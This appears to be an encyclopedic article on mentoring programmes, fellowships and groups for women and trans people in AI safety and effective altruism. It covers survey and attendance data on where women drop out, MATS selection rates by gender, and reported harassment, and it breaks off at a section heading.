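# Groups for women and trans people in AI safety: reasons, results and risks

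## What are these groups, and what field do they serve?

Groups for women and trans people in AI safety are mentoring programmes, fellowships, regular meetups and online communities that admit people by gender and help them work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Many also admit non-binary people. The earliest started in 2019 and developed within effective altruism, a movement that has provided much of the field's money and many of its recruits. Most people in both AI safety and effective altruism are men.

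### The field and the movement behind it

Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Much of the debate concerns loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as AI systems acting outside any human control, with people able to regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in wish to preserve itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds such scenarios only weakly plausible,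 but recommends that governments keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible.

AI safety is the research and policy field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Its technical side includes alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Its policy side, usually called governance, deals with laws, standards and international agreements. People do this work in AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in government institutes, in universities and in many small non-profits. Roughly 1,100 people worked in the field full-time in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022.

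Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Its members took up AI risk early, and its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), pays for a good deal of AI safety research. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity founded in Oxford in 2012, runs conferences and online courses and supports local groups. After two years of decline, CEA recorded a 20 to 25% increase in the number of people using its programmes in 2025. Many AI safety researchers have no tie to EA, and some organisations now keep their distance from it, but EA conferences and career advice remain among the most common ways into the field.

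### How people enter

Most newcomers start with a course. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and now teaches AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity in small groups, online and for free. Its first AI safety course, in 2022, had 400 participants, and the total since then is more than 10,000, according to its *About us* page. It also offers grants of up to $20,000 for a small project or an event, and of $20,000 to $200,000 for someone who wants to leave a job and move into the field.

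Employers seem to value the courses. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations what they look for in a hire (*Survey results*, 2025). BlueDot's courses topped the list of recommended preparation, ahead of the Talos Fellowship and MATS. Several leaders thought a course or fellowship gave an able candidate enough background in AI for most jobs outside technical research.

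MATS, a research fellowship, is far harder to get into. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round, and it made about 120 offers, or one for every eighteen applicants. It pairs newcomers with established mentors for ten to twelve weeks, in Berkeley, in London or remotely. Since late 2021 it has supported more than 500 researchers, with over 100 mentors from places such as Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. In its autumn 2026 round, MATS paid fellows $5,000 a month, gave them another $8,000 a month for computing, and covered housing, meals and travel.

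MATS reports that 75% of the fellows who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This figure is hard to interpret because MATS accepts one applicant in eighteen, and the people it picks might well have found such work anyway. A difference in results that arises because different people joined, not because the programme changed them, is called a selection effect. To learn the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened with the programme and what would have happened without it, one would have to follow similar applicants whom MATS turned down. Women's programmes that quote their members' later careers have the same problem.

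CEA organises the EA Global conferences and supports local volunteers who organise smaller sister events called EAGx. *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* describes both as usually lasting two or three days, with talks, workshops and many chances to network. The organisers of the 2025 London conference estimate in *A reflection on EA Global London* that attendees held more than 10,000 meetings over the weekend. CEA (2025) counts over 18,000 attendances at EA Global since 2018 and, by the attendees' own reckoning, over 155,000 "meaningful connections", or between eight and nine per attendance. At the London conference in May 2026, for example, MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met people from the funder Longview Philanthropy, the research institute Epoch AI and the British government's AI institute. However, EA Global selects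 its attendees and looks for people who have already begun to act on the movement's ideas, so a complete outsider may not get in.

Between conferences, people meet at shared offices, local groups' evenings and informal gatherings. The same few people are often responsible for several of these places. Two co-founders of MATS, for example, also co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for the field.

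One research manager at MATS has been through nearly all of these stages. He found AI safety through 80,000 Hours, left a physics doctorate in 2018 to learn software engineering, took an introductory course in 2024 and went through the training programme ML4Good in 2025. He then did research as a MATS fellow before joining the staff.

### Why contacts count for so much

Anyone can apply to a BlueDot course, but further along it matters a great deal who can vouch for a candidate, because supervisors are scarce. In interviews for MATS in late 2025, 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders told John Teichman that the field has too few senior people who can guide beginners, and that each can take on only a handful before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations therefore look for people who need little guidance, and they fear a bad hire because they have nobody to spare to deal with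 the problems. They consider the best evidence about a candidate to be having worked with the person or the word of a colleague they trust, and they rate this above credentials, interviews and even publications. An ordinary academic reference counts for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Teichman's account is a synthesis of impressions, mostly from technical organisations, and MATS has some interest in the conclusion, since it provides the long period of observation that employers say they want. But candidates describe much the same thing. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and with seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that were meant to probe a candidate's values but in practice tested familiarity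 with the community: which events the person had attended, which programmes they had been through, and whether they used the right vocabulary. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. One interviewee said a CV gets 30 seconds, and in that time a name or programme the reader recognises must help a good deal.

Some jobs never reach a public advertisement at all. Managers ask around for suggestions, or a volunteer or short-term contractor turns into an employee.

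Skills and credentials matter as well as contacts. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, which drew a little over 100 replies, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research skills and 30 with strengthening their résumé, while 24 named professional connections and 21 named a mentor's reference. The reference and the résumé line also depend partly on who vouches for whom. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed urged candidates to publish their work, which requires no introduction, and to attend events and get to know people, especially in Washington.

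Most of the people who could supply a reference are men. If a woman finds it harder to get to know them, for whatever reason, she misses out on both companionship and the evidence that employers trust most. Women in effective altruism are, if anything, more likely than men to say that personal contacts were important to their getting involved. This doesn't show whether women have fewer useful contacts than men, but it does mean that anyone with few is at a serious disadvantage.

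### Four kinds of group, three aims

An affinity group is a group within a larger field or community whose membership is based on a shared identity, in this case gender. Four kinds exist in and around AI safety.

One-to-one mentoring pairs a newcomer with someone more experienced, who gives advice over several months and can make introductions. Magnify Mentoring, which began in effective altruism, works this way. Because these mentors may never see a newcomer's research, they may find it easier to recommend the person's character than the research itself.

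Research fellowships with a gender rule come closer to providing what employers ask for, because each fellow does a project under a supervisor who sees her work. Athena, a programme for women in technical alignment research, is the main example. These fellowships are expensive to run and can take only a few people at a time.

Recurring meetups require much less from everyone. An organiser called birtes announced one July evening on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, and invited all women and genderqueer people in the EA community, including those who knew nothing about AI safety. The plan was an introductory talk, a second talk by Athena's founder, a discussion about working in a heavily male field, and vegan snacks. Participants will get to know people if they come every month, but a single visit provides little more than a pleasant evening and perhaps a useful tip.

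Private online groups are mailing lists or chat channels with restricted membership. Members can ask questions they would rather not ask in front of colleagues, share job openings and compare experiences, at any hour and from any country. Outsiders can't see the discussions, which is much of the groups' appeal but also makes their effects hard to study.

A group may aim for recruitment, retention, inclusion or some combination. Recruitment means bringing people into the field, from first contact through application to a first job. Retention means keeping them there, and inclusion means giving them equal access to mentors, information, respect and safety. A group can achieve one of these without the others. An introductory evening may produce several applications but not help a woman in her third year who is thinking of leaving. A private chat group may persuade her to stay while her colleagues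 treat her as before, which improves retention but not inclusion. Conversely, a workplace may treat women well and still lose them to better-paid jobs elsewhere.

### Forerunners and first groups

Women in computing formed groups like these long before AI safety existed as a field. In 1987 the computer scientist Anita Borg collected the email addresses of 20 women at a conference on operating systems in Austin, Texas, and started a mailing list, Systers. It had around 2,000 members by the mid-1990s. Members discussed technical problems, childcare at conferences and harassment, and had to stick to the subject of women and computing. By 1993 critics were accusing the list of reverse discrimination. Borg replied that women in the field were often cut off from one another. Many members indeed had no female colleague at their workplace.

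Women in Machine Learning (WiML) grew out of a conversation in a hotel room. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which systems improve by learning from data. The field had so few women that the researcher Hanna Wallach and a colleague were thrilled to find 25. The first workshop took place in 2006 alongside the Grace Hopper Celebration, a large conference for women in computing. It drew 100 people according to Microsoft's *Finding a community*, or 60 according to *Amy Greenwald Delivers Opening Remarks At Women In Machine Learning* (Polhemus, 2015). Greenwald, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote the proposal for the grant that paid for students to attend.

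WiML's stated goals are to increase the number of women in machine learning, help them succeed professionally, and increase their influence in the community. The last two goals concern women already in the field rather than recruitment. WiML was still active in 2026, when it held a symposium at the International Conference on Machine Learning (WiML, 2026).

Queer in AI started even less formally. At NeurIPS 2017, one of the largest AI conferences, a few researchers angry at the lack of a queer community opened a forum on the conference app and met for coffee, as *Rebuilding Trust* (2021) recounts. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives 2018 as the founding year and names William Agnew, Raphael Gontijo Lopes and Eva Breznik as the founders. By 2021 the group's online community had more than 500 members. Volunteers run the group without a formal hierarchy, which *Queer In AI* (2023)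 presents as a deliberate choice. The group is for queer people in general, not only women and trans people. Of the around 100 respondents to its 2020 survey, 37% were cisgender men (men who are not trans), 26% cisgender women, 5% trans women and 2.5% trans men.

Groups specifically for EA and AI safety followed from 2019:

- 2019: Kathryn Mecrow-Flynn and Catherine Low start WANBAM (Women and Non-Binary Altruism Mentorship), later renamed Magnify Mentoring, according to the EA Forum's *Magnify Mentoring*.
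- 2020: Effective Altruism Funds, a grant-maker, begins to support WANBAM, which receives nearly $130,000 from it by July 2022.
- 2023: Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute open a mentorship in AI forecasting for women, non-binary and trans people, announced in Epoch AI's *Epoch and FRI mentorship program summer 2023*.
- 2025: Athena, which had earlier brought over 25 people to a retreat in Oxford, advertises ten weeks of remote mentoring in *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*.

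## How many women work on AI risk, and at what point are they lost?

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety, so estimates of women's share come from voluntary surveys, training programmes' counts of their own applicants, and local groups' attendance records. Women seem to make up between a quarter and a third of the people now trying to enter the field. They made up perhaps one in ten alignment researchers in 2024. The clearest loss anyone has measured happens between a woman's first event and her second.

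### Head counts

Researchers have surveyed effective altruists every year or two since 2014. In 2024 they received 2,078 responses. Of the people who gave their gender, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, 4% were non-binary and 0.9% described their gender in their own words. Women made up 22.5% of respondents in 2014 and 29.8% in 2018. Their share has since fluctuated between 26% and 30%, most recently falling from 29.3% in 2022. The share who described themselves as neither men nor women rose from 1.6% in 2014 to 4.9% in 2024.

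Nobody can check how well the respondents represent the movement, because its true make-up is unknown. People who are less involved probably answer less often. The 2024 survey also had about 40% fewer answers to the gender question than the 2022 survey, so the recent drop in women's share may only reflect a change in who took part.

Women make up a larger share of people who joined effective altruism recently than of those who joined long ago. The movement may have started to recruit a larger share of women, or it may have always recruited the same share but lost women at a higher rate than men. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and the same problem affects every comparison between junior and senior people in AI safety.

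Alignment research was far more male than the wider effective altruism movement in 2024. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. There were almost nine men for every woman among the alignment researchers and about two for every woman among the other effective altruists. Among alignment researchers with less than six months' experience, the ratio seems to have been closer to five to one.

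These figures are rough. Nine to one among 125 people means about a dozen women, so a few more replies from women would have changed the ratio a good deal. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, found nearly all its respondents through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers, so the sample probably had too many men. In an EA survey from about 2017, men were 73% of all respondents, but 79% of those who belonged to the EA Forum and 85% of those who used LessWrong. AE Studio's survey did reach people with influence, as 18% of its alignment researchers led or helped to lead an organisation in the field.

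MATS had a less extreme ratio among its fellows at about the same time. Its winter 2023–24 round had 4.6 men for every woman among applicants, 4 among fellows and 12 among mentors. By the summer 2024 round, the ratio among applicants had fallen to 2.6, so women went from 18% to 28% of the men and women who applied.

More recent counts are closer to that last figure. ARENA, a five-week programme in London that teaches the programming and machine-learning skills used in AI safety research, had ten women among its 29 participants in January 2026, up from six of 27 in the previous round. A difference of four people could easily be chance. ARENA chose these participants from about 370 applicants, whose gender it doesn't report.

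Women are a minority in AI generally. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses data from the firm Zeki, which identifies AI authors and inventors by the research, datasets and models they have produced. In 2025, women made up about 28% of this group in the United States and 27% in Britain. Their share was highest in Saudi Arabia, at 32%, and below 20% in Brazil, Japan and South Korea. It has hardly changed since 2010 in almost every country. The data exclude China.

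The baseline depends on who is counted. Among LinkedIn members in the United States in 2025, women were 34% of AI professionals but only 26% of new hires for AI roles, compared with half of new hires for other roles, according to figures collected by WomenTech Network. CIO Dive, also using LinkedIn data, reports that the gap is widest among leaders.

By these standards, the people now entering AI safety are about as male as AI in general. The alignment researchers of 2024 were much more male, and MATS's mentors even more male. Some of that difference must be due to fewer women applying when the older researchers joined. How much is due to women leaving is unknown.

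The published results of the EA survey and MATS give no separate figure for trans people. They presumably count trans women as women and trans men as men, so the number of trans people in the field is also unknown.

### Who comes back after a first event

The best evidence on who stays is old and comes from effective altruism rather than AI safety. Two analysts examined attendance records from June 2016 to March 2018 for EA London, a local effective altruism group. They used software to guess each person's gender from their name and corrected some guesses by hand. This method could not identify non-binary people, and it may have misclassified some of those who came only once or twice.

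EA London had little trouble attracting women. Of the 1,282 people who came at least once, 601 were women. But only 20% of the women came back, compared with 31% of the men.

| Events attended | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 681 | 601 | 47% |
| 2 or more | 208 | 120 | 37% |
| 3 or more | 121 | 62 | 34% |
| 4 or more | 94 | 37 | 28% |
| 7 or more | 44 | 12 | 21% |
| 10 or more | 27 | 8 | 23% |

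If women had returned at the same rate as men, about 184 would have come a second time, 64 more than did. The gap grows over the next two visits, and 14% of the men and 6% of the women came at least four times. After that, women's share changes much less, so women who had become regulars were apparently not much more likely to drop out than men who had, although the numbers are very small.

The records may exaggerate the gap. They start in June 2016, so anyone who was already a regular by then looks like a newcomer who returned. If the existing regulars were mostly men, the men's return rate overstates how often male newcomers came back.

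Women's share of attendance varied by type of event. Men and women were about equally likely to attend talks and reading groups. Across all events other than socials, women accounted for 56% of attendances in 2016, 45% in 2017 and 49% in early 2018. At socials, they accounted for 40%, 33% and 34%. Strategy meetings were also heavily male. Pubs alone can't explain the gap at socials, because picnics, hikes, restaurant meals and Disney film nights had similar ratios. An organiser in Cambridge noticed the same pattern at pub socials there, including those for newcomers.

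A woman who goes to the talks and skips the socials may learn as much as anyone else, but she has fewer chances to get to know people who could later recommend her. She also has less say in the group's plans if she skips strategy meetings.

The data don't support the idea that women stop coming after their first event because they were outnumbered there. Women who came only once had gone to an event where, on average, 49% of attendees were women, compared with 45% at the first event for women who came back. Half of the women who came five times or more had started at an event where women were under 40% of the audience.

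This result is useful but not conclusive. Events for newcomers had a fairly even gender balance and presumably drew many people who were only curious. A woman whose first event was a strategy meeting may already have been keen, and her enthusiasm could hide any discouraging effect of being among mostly men. The comparison also covers only the first event, so it would miss any discouragement that builds up over several.

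A rival explanation is academic background. Effective altruism appeals to people from quantitative subjects, most of which have more men than women. The women who tried an event in London may have come from other subjects more often than the men did. If people from those subjects tend not to return, whatever their gender, women would return less often even if gender had no direct effect. Comparing men and women from the same subject would test this, but the attendance lists don't record what anyone studied.

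Differences in background may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Women attended the lectures about as often as men but avoided the social events, which required no interest in statistics. If they were simply less interested in the movement's ideas, they would probably have avoided the lectures first. Women's own accounts of their reasons are separate evidence that attendance lists can't replace.

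### What men and women want to work on

Men's and women's interests differ at a later stage, among applicants to MATS. MATS compared the research interests of 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 rounds who gave their gender. Interest was most skewed towards men in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations happen inside an AI model, and most skewed towards women in AI governance. Women were also more interested than men in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people.

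One possible reason is people's previous field of study or work. Men make up roughly 80% of software engineers and physicists and 60% of mathematicians, while women make up about 60% of people in the humanities. Few people learn to analyze the inner workings of a neural network without some training in programming or mathematics, so the pool for that kind of research would be mostly male even if AI safety treated everyone perfectly.

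The 2024 EA survey found a related pattern in career plans. Men were more likely than women to plan to do good through research or by earning money to give away, while women were more likely to plan to build organisations or communities, or to work in communication. Women also seemed more likely to choose government and policy, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Men and women may disagree about the work itself. In AE Studio's survey, female alignment researchers differed from male ones on whether alignment research needs an engineering-style background. They also favoured "controlling" AI systems less and "coexistence" with them more. The sample included only about a dozen women, so this is weak evidence. If the differences are real, recruiting few women also leaves one view of the problem underrepresented in the field.

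A person's interests affect how many places are open to them. In MATS's summer 2026 round, where applicants could choose more than one track, 1,683 chose empirical research (experiments on AI models) and 445 chose policy and strategy. MATS made offers to 107 (6.4%) of those who chose the empirical track and 17 (3.8%) of those who chose policy, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Applicants interested in governance therefore had poorer odds, whether they were men or women. Friends can also shape these interests, since people tend to hear about a topic from friends who work on it.

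### Who applies to MATS and who gets through

Whether women are lost at selection is easier to study, because MATS has published figures on both applicants and successful candidates. MATS (2026) is a set of 31 analyses of applications to MATS's recent rounds, dated 10 May 2026. It has no named author, but MATS almost certainly produced it, since it draws on MATS's anonymised application records and recommends changes to the next round. The part on gender, *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, covers rounds 7 to 10, ending with the summer 2026 round.

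| Round | Women among applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 31 of 377 (8.2%) | 14 of 126 (11.1%) |
| 8 | 27% | 42 of 597 (7.0%) | 12 of 228 (5.3%) |
| 9 | 29% | 45 of 484 (9.3%) | 21 of 205 (10.2%) |
| 10 | 31% | 76 of 918 (8.3%) | 30 of 430 (7.0%) |
| All four | 29% | 194 of 2,376 (8.2%) | 77 of 989 (7.8%) |

Applicants pass if mentors rank them as good enough. For rounds 7 and 8, MATS used a proxy for acceptance data, and for rounds 9 and 10 it had the real data. Passing does not guarantee a place. In round 10, mentors ranked 189 applicants as good enough, but MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

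Women did slightly better than men in two rounds and slightly worse in the other two. If they had passed at the men's rate throughout, about 81 would have got through instead of 77. If as many women as men had applied and women's pass rates had stayed the same, about 185 would have got through. Women were therefore underrepresented among successful candidates almost entirely because fewer women than men applied.

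That shortage is shrinking. There were 3.0 male applicants for every woman in round 7 and 2.1 in round 10. MATS says it can't tell whether its own efforts or outside changes caused this. Only women's share grew, while the share of non-binary applicants fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. Seven of the 70 non-binary applicants (10%) passed, but a couple of different decisions would change that rate a lot.

Even the women's figures are uncertain. By the usual statistical standard, the results for all four rounds are compatible with a true pass rate for women anywhere from about 2.4 percentage points below the men's to 1.6 points above it. On a pass rate of 8%, a two-point gap would be a serious disadvantage. Many applicants' gender is also missing. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 5,838 completed applications to these four rounds, but the gender analysis covers only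 3,435 of them, or 59%. If the people who left the question blank were unlike those who answered, the true shares and pass rates could be rather different.

Even if the rates really are equal, MATS may not be treating men and women equally, because the two groups of applicants may not be equally good. For example, women might apply only when they are confident of being qualified, while men also apply when they are less sure. If 12% of the women and 8% of the men then met the standard, mentors who passed 8% of each would be turning away a third of the qualified women and none of the qualified men. If the women who applied were instead less well prepared than the men, equal rates would mean that mentors were favouring women. We can't tell from the figures which of these is closer to the truth.

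Pooling all applicants can also mislead. In round 10, mentors ranked 11% of applicants to the theory track and 7% of those to the policy track. If women apply more often for policy, as their interests suggest, their overall pass rate should be somewhat lower than men's even if mentors are completely fair within each track. An equal overall rate would then mean that women did better than men in at least one track. MATS doesn't break down its results by both gender and track, or by stage. Before mentors saw any applications in round 10, an automated screen and a scoring system that also used a language model had removed nearly two thirds of them. Women might do worse in the scoring and better with the mentors, or the other way round, and the final totals wouldn't show it.

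Mentors' later ratings of their fellows could help show whether women had to meet a higher standard to be admitted. If they did, the women who got in should on average do better than the men. MATS collects such ratings, but its gender analysis ends at admission. Even a good study of the ratings would have limits, since MATS finds that information from applications explains at most about a quarter of the variation in ratings.

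The selection criteria may also favour people who are already well connected. A reference from an AI safety organisation predicts success in the MATS process better than any other type of reference. A woman who stopped going to events after the first one is unlikely to have such a reference and may well never apply. If she doesn't apply, the applicant pool is more male, but the pass rates don't change.

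Round 10 was the first in which MATS reviewed applications centrally, with some details hidden from the reviewers. Before that, each mentor's team reviewed its own applicants, with some central review added in round 9. Women's results didn't visibly change in round 10. Hiding names and similar details is a common remedy for bias, so their results might have improved if bias had been holding them back. But a single round with 30 successful women is too little to rule out a modest effect, and MATS changed much else about the process at the same time.

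### Where each kind of group could help

Recurring meetups are best placed to bring newcomers back after a first event, because they give them a date to return. In the London data, women stayed away from socials but came to talks about as often as men, and a better gender balance at the first event wasn't associated with a higher chance of return. A monthly women's drinks evening might therefore achieve less than a monthly talk or reading group. The July evening that birtes announced, with two talks and a discussion, was closer to what women in London attended.

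One-to-one mentoring can affect the next step, from interest to application. A mentor can tell a woman which programmes suit her and that she is ready to apply. This would be especially valuable if women do hold back until they feel sure. But the gains are limited because few applicants get in. If a mentoring scheme persuaded 100 more women to apply to MATS, and they were as well prepared as the women who apply now, about eight would get in.

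Research fellowships for women could raise that number, because fellows can apply with a finished project and a supervisor's reference. Athena focuses on technical alignment, where women are scarcest. It offers less to the many women who would rather work on governance, and they may need policy fellowships or contacts in government instead.

Private online groups can reach women at any stage, including those already working in the field. The groups could affect how many of those women stay and, in time, how many are senior enough to be mentors. It is hard to say how much retention could improve, because no one seems to have published data on how many women leave AI safety jobs or whether they leave sooner than men.

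## What do women say drives them away?

Women in effective altruism and AI safety describe obstacles ranging from a lack of free time to sexual harassment. On average, women rate the movement almost as highly as men do, but a few describe serious harm, and in one case outside investigators agreed. Nearly all the evidence comes from women who stayed long enough to answer a survey or who later wrote about what had happened to them. Most of it concerns effective altruism as a whole and applies to AI safety only as far as the two overlap.

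### How welcome women feel

In the 2018 EA Survey, women rated the movement as somewhat less welcoming than men did, mainly because more men chose "very welcoming" and more women gave a neutral answer. Only 6% of all respondents called the movement unwelcoming, and women weren't much more likely than men to do so. Gender, year of joining, local group membership and the other factors examined explained just 2 to 3% of the variation in answers. People who prioritized AI risk found the movement more welcoming than people who prioritized global poverty, though most of the AI risk group were presumably men.

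CEA, which organises EA Global, got a similar result in 2022 when it asked attendees to rate how welcome they felt at the conference from 1 to 5. Men gave an average score of 4.56, and women and non-binary people gave 4.46. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but CEA considered it small and not a major problem. Men and women were about equally likely to recommend the conference.

These results make it unlikely that most women find the climate hostile, but a few could. If 97 out of every 100 women had felt as welcome as the men and the other three had given the lowest possible score, the average would have been 4.45, almost exactly what CEA found. Mild discomfort among many women could also produce that average.

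Both surveys also miss people who had already left. CEA pointed out that people who feel less welcome may not return to take the next survey. In the 2018 survey, people who had joined by 2015 rated the movement lower than newer members did, even though the unhappiest early members had presumably left.

The 2019 EA Survey asked respondents whether they knew anyone who had once been engaged in effective altruism and no longer was. About 27% of 1,553 respondents did. The reasons they gave most often for the person leaving were a lack of interest in the ideas (31%), bad experiences with other members (30%), a lack of concrete ways to act on the ideas (28%) and a lack of friends or community (25%). They mentioned bad experiences more often when the person had been very deeply involved. But these reasons are second-hand, a bad experience could be anything from rudeness to assault, and the published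 results don't separate the women who left from the men.

### Everyday obstacles

Some women find it intimidating to join a group of men, according to participants in a session on how to engage more women, which Bakker and Bos ran at EAGxRotterdam in November 2022. About 60 people came, roughly 40 of them women. In groups of five, they spent 15 minutes discussing possible causes of the gender gap and 15 discussing solutions. Their answers are guesses rather than survey results. Some participants had known about effective altruism for only a few weeks, and Bakker and Bos warn that their own prompts probably influenced the answers.

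One alignment researcher with five years' experience has written that she is often the only woman at lab meetings and workshops, and very often the only one who isn't married to one of the men. This doesn't bother her, but she thinks she is unusual and suspects that other women stay away. But in the EA London attendance records, women who were more heavily outnumbered at their first event were no less likely to return, so the evidence that being outnumbered drives women away is weak, at least for a first visit. It may matter more to someone who would be the only woman on a team every working day.

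The shortage of senior women, for example among MATS's mentors, is much better documented than its effects. Participants in Rotterdam also thought few keynote speakers were women. But at EA Global that year, women and non-binary people made up 43% of speakers and hosts, compared with 33% of attendees. CEA approaches possible speakers from underrepresented groups early and tracks the balance as people accept. Seeing a woman on stage may show a newcomer that a career in the field is possible, but it is not the same as having a supervisor. No one seems to have tested whether women in AI safety stay longer if they have a senior woman to turn to.

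The style of debate is another common complaint. In Rotterdam, participants felt men dominated discussions and that people didn't always take women seriously. Someone described a "best epistemics competition", a contest over who reasons best. In London, a regular attendee ran two focus groups in summer 2018, one with four men and one with three women, including herself. One of the women found it uncomfortable to challenge people's beliefs. But both men and women had sometimes felt ill-informed or not clever enough, and some participants enjoyed the arguments.

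Hearing anti-feminist views also made the London women uncomfortable. They had assumed that other members would be feminists, but felt they had to prove that women were at a disadvantage at all. People disagree about whether the movement should do anything about this. In the discussion of Bakker and Bos's report, one commenter argued that courting feminist scholars would appeal to highly educated liberal professionals rather than to women in general. Another cited a poll in which 61% of American women, including 42% of those who leaned Republican, said "feminist" described them very or somewhat well. The poll weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because many women who call themselves feminists may have no interest in academic feminism.

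The London groups mentioned time more than any other drawback. The women stressed it more than the men did, because going to an EA event often meant missing something else they would have enjoyed. Being busy was also the most common reason for losing interest in the 2019 EA Survey, at 18%, though that figure combines men and women.

The London women had much the same reasons as the men for coming and for staying away. They said drawbacks specific to their gender were not a major factor. This is evidence against the idea that sexism explains most of the gap in attendance. But the organiser had interviewed the people of each gender who came most often, so these were the women least likely to have been put off. Women who came twice and gave up might have told her something different, and she recommended interviewing them next.

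### When a mentor asks for a date

The alignment researcher who was so often the only woman at workshops had a more serious problem finding a supervisor. She wrote that for a while it felt as if every senior researcher she approached for mentorship "tried to date me instead" and then avoided her after she turned him down. Most of these men were respectful, but she says it happened so systematically that it had serious consequences for her career.

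These men may all have done nothing wrong by ordinary standards. People generally see no harm in asking someone out once and accepting a refusal, and some of the men may have kept their distance out of courtesy. But a woman could lose a possible supervisor each time she refuses. Suppose that ten people supervise work on her topic, nine of them men, and that three of the men ask her out and then avoid her. She has seven possible supervisors left, while a man at the same stage still has ten. She also loses possible references, which matter a lot in this field. A woman who foresees this may accept a date she doesn't want, or stop approaching senior men.

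This is one woman's account, and nobody seems to have counted how often such things happen. She also considers AI safety much less overtly hostile to women than neighbouring communities she has known. Women in the London focus group recalled milder behaviour, such as men flirting clumsily at socials or continually sending messages, but they didn't think effective altruism was worse than other places. Participants in Rotterdam also complained of men asking women out in professional settings.

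Some of them proposed a rule under which women could ask men out but men couldn't ask women. That seems too broad, because it would apply even where neither person has any influence over the other's career. A narrower rule could forbid mentors to pursue anyone who has asked them for supervision, regardless of gender. It would not affect most dating in a small field. But someone would have to enforce it, and usually nobody is in charge of informal mentoring.

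It is harder to say when other people's private lives put professional pressure on women. In November 2026 the *Washington Free Beacon* reported critics' claim that women in the industry were under pressure to attend sex parties popular with AI company employees. Reason's *AI orgy gossip gets packaged as #MeToo* (2026) replied that the report contained no evidence that anyone at the companies pressed female employees to go. That is a good answer to an accusation against employers. Women could still lose useful contacts by staying away if people who make hiring decisions get to know one another at such parties, but this too would need evidence.

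### TIME's report and the replies to it

*Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023), an article in TIME magazine, reported that seven women connected to effective altruism had described harassment, coercion and sexual assault within the community. *EA sexual harassment and abuse*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes one woman's account from the article. She said that three times in one year, men at informal gatherings had tried to persuade her to join a "polycule", a group of people linked by overlapping romantic relationships, and that when she declined, they shamed or pressured her and called monogamy less rational. These are allegations made to a journalist, not findings, and seven accounts can't show how common such behaviour was.

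One of the women who spoke to TIME, an alignment researcher, later published her own account under the name Lucretia, partly to correct what she saw as distortions in the press. She believes that sexual abuse, and retaliation from an AI community in Silicon Valley when she reported it, held back her research career. She has stayed in the field and found a research community in another city where she feels safe.

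Lucretia puts much of the blame on shared houses and parties where a few wealthy men have power over young newcomers. She thinks women may be safer in companies, which at least have HR departments, and she urges women to form their own networks for support and advice. Her experience illustrates how harassment and its aftermath can damage a career in alignment, but it can't establish her wider claim that sexual violence is systemic in Silicon Valley.

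*Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), written by a member of the movement for Vox's Future Perfect section, called the stories in TIME horrifying and explained why preventing more misconduct would be difficult. Effective altruism is a loose community without a clear hierarchy, and CEA has authority over only part of it. CEA can bar someone from its own conferences, for example, but not from a private party.

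Members of the movement also argued in 2023 about how to treat accusations. One woman thought people should believe most women who report misconduct, just as they believe most people who report other things. A sceptic replied that "harassment" covers a wide range of behaviour and that people from different countries draw the line in different places. He didn't think an accusation from someone he hardly knew should be enough to justify severe penalties. Another commenter pointed out that if a woman credibly accuses a man of assault and the group lets him stay until someone has proved it, she will probably leave. The group therefore loses someone whether it removes him or waits, though this doesn't mean that the accuser is always right.

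CEA had started looking into women's experiences shortly before TIME's report. In *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women*, Low, Oak and Grabowski (2023) write that this work began in December 2022, after some very sad posts by women on the EA Forum. They planned to combine survey data, conference feedback and reports to CEA's Community Health team, which handles complaints about conduct in the movement. They were open to finding that things were really bad or that, on the whole, they were not.

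The team went on to interview members, wrote a long internal document and sent recommendations to various organisations and local groups. It later gave "bureaucratic reasons" for not publishing a summary. A separate survey in December 2023 covered sexual harassment and gender-related experiences. The same team had requested it, according to *Announcing surveys on community health, causes, and harassment*. The survey's results don't seem to be public either. Together, the review and the survey might show how common harassment is in effective altruism, but without them, both critics and defenders have to rely on individual stories.

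### Frances Lorenz's complaint

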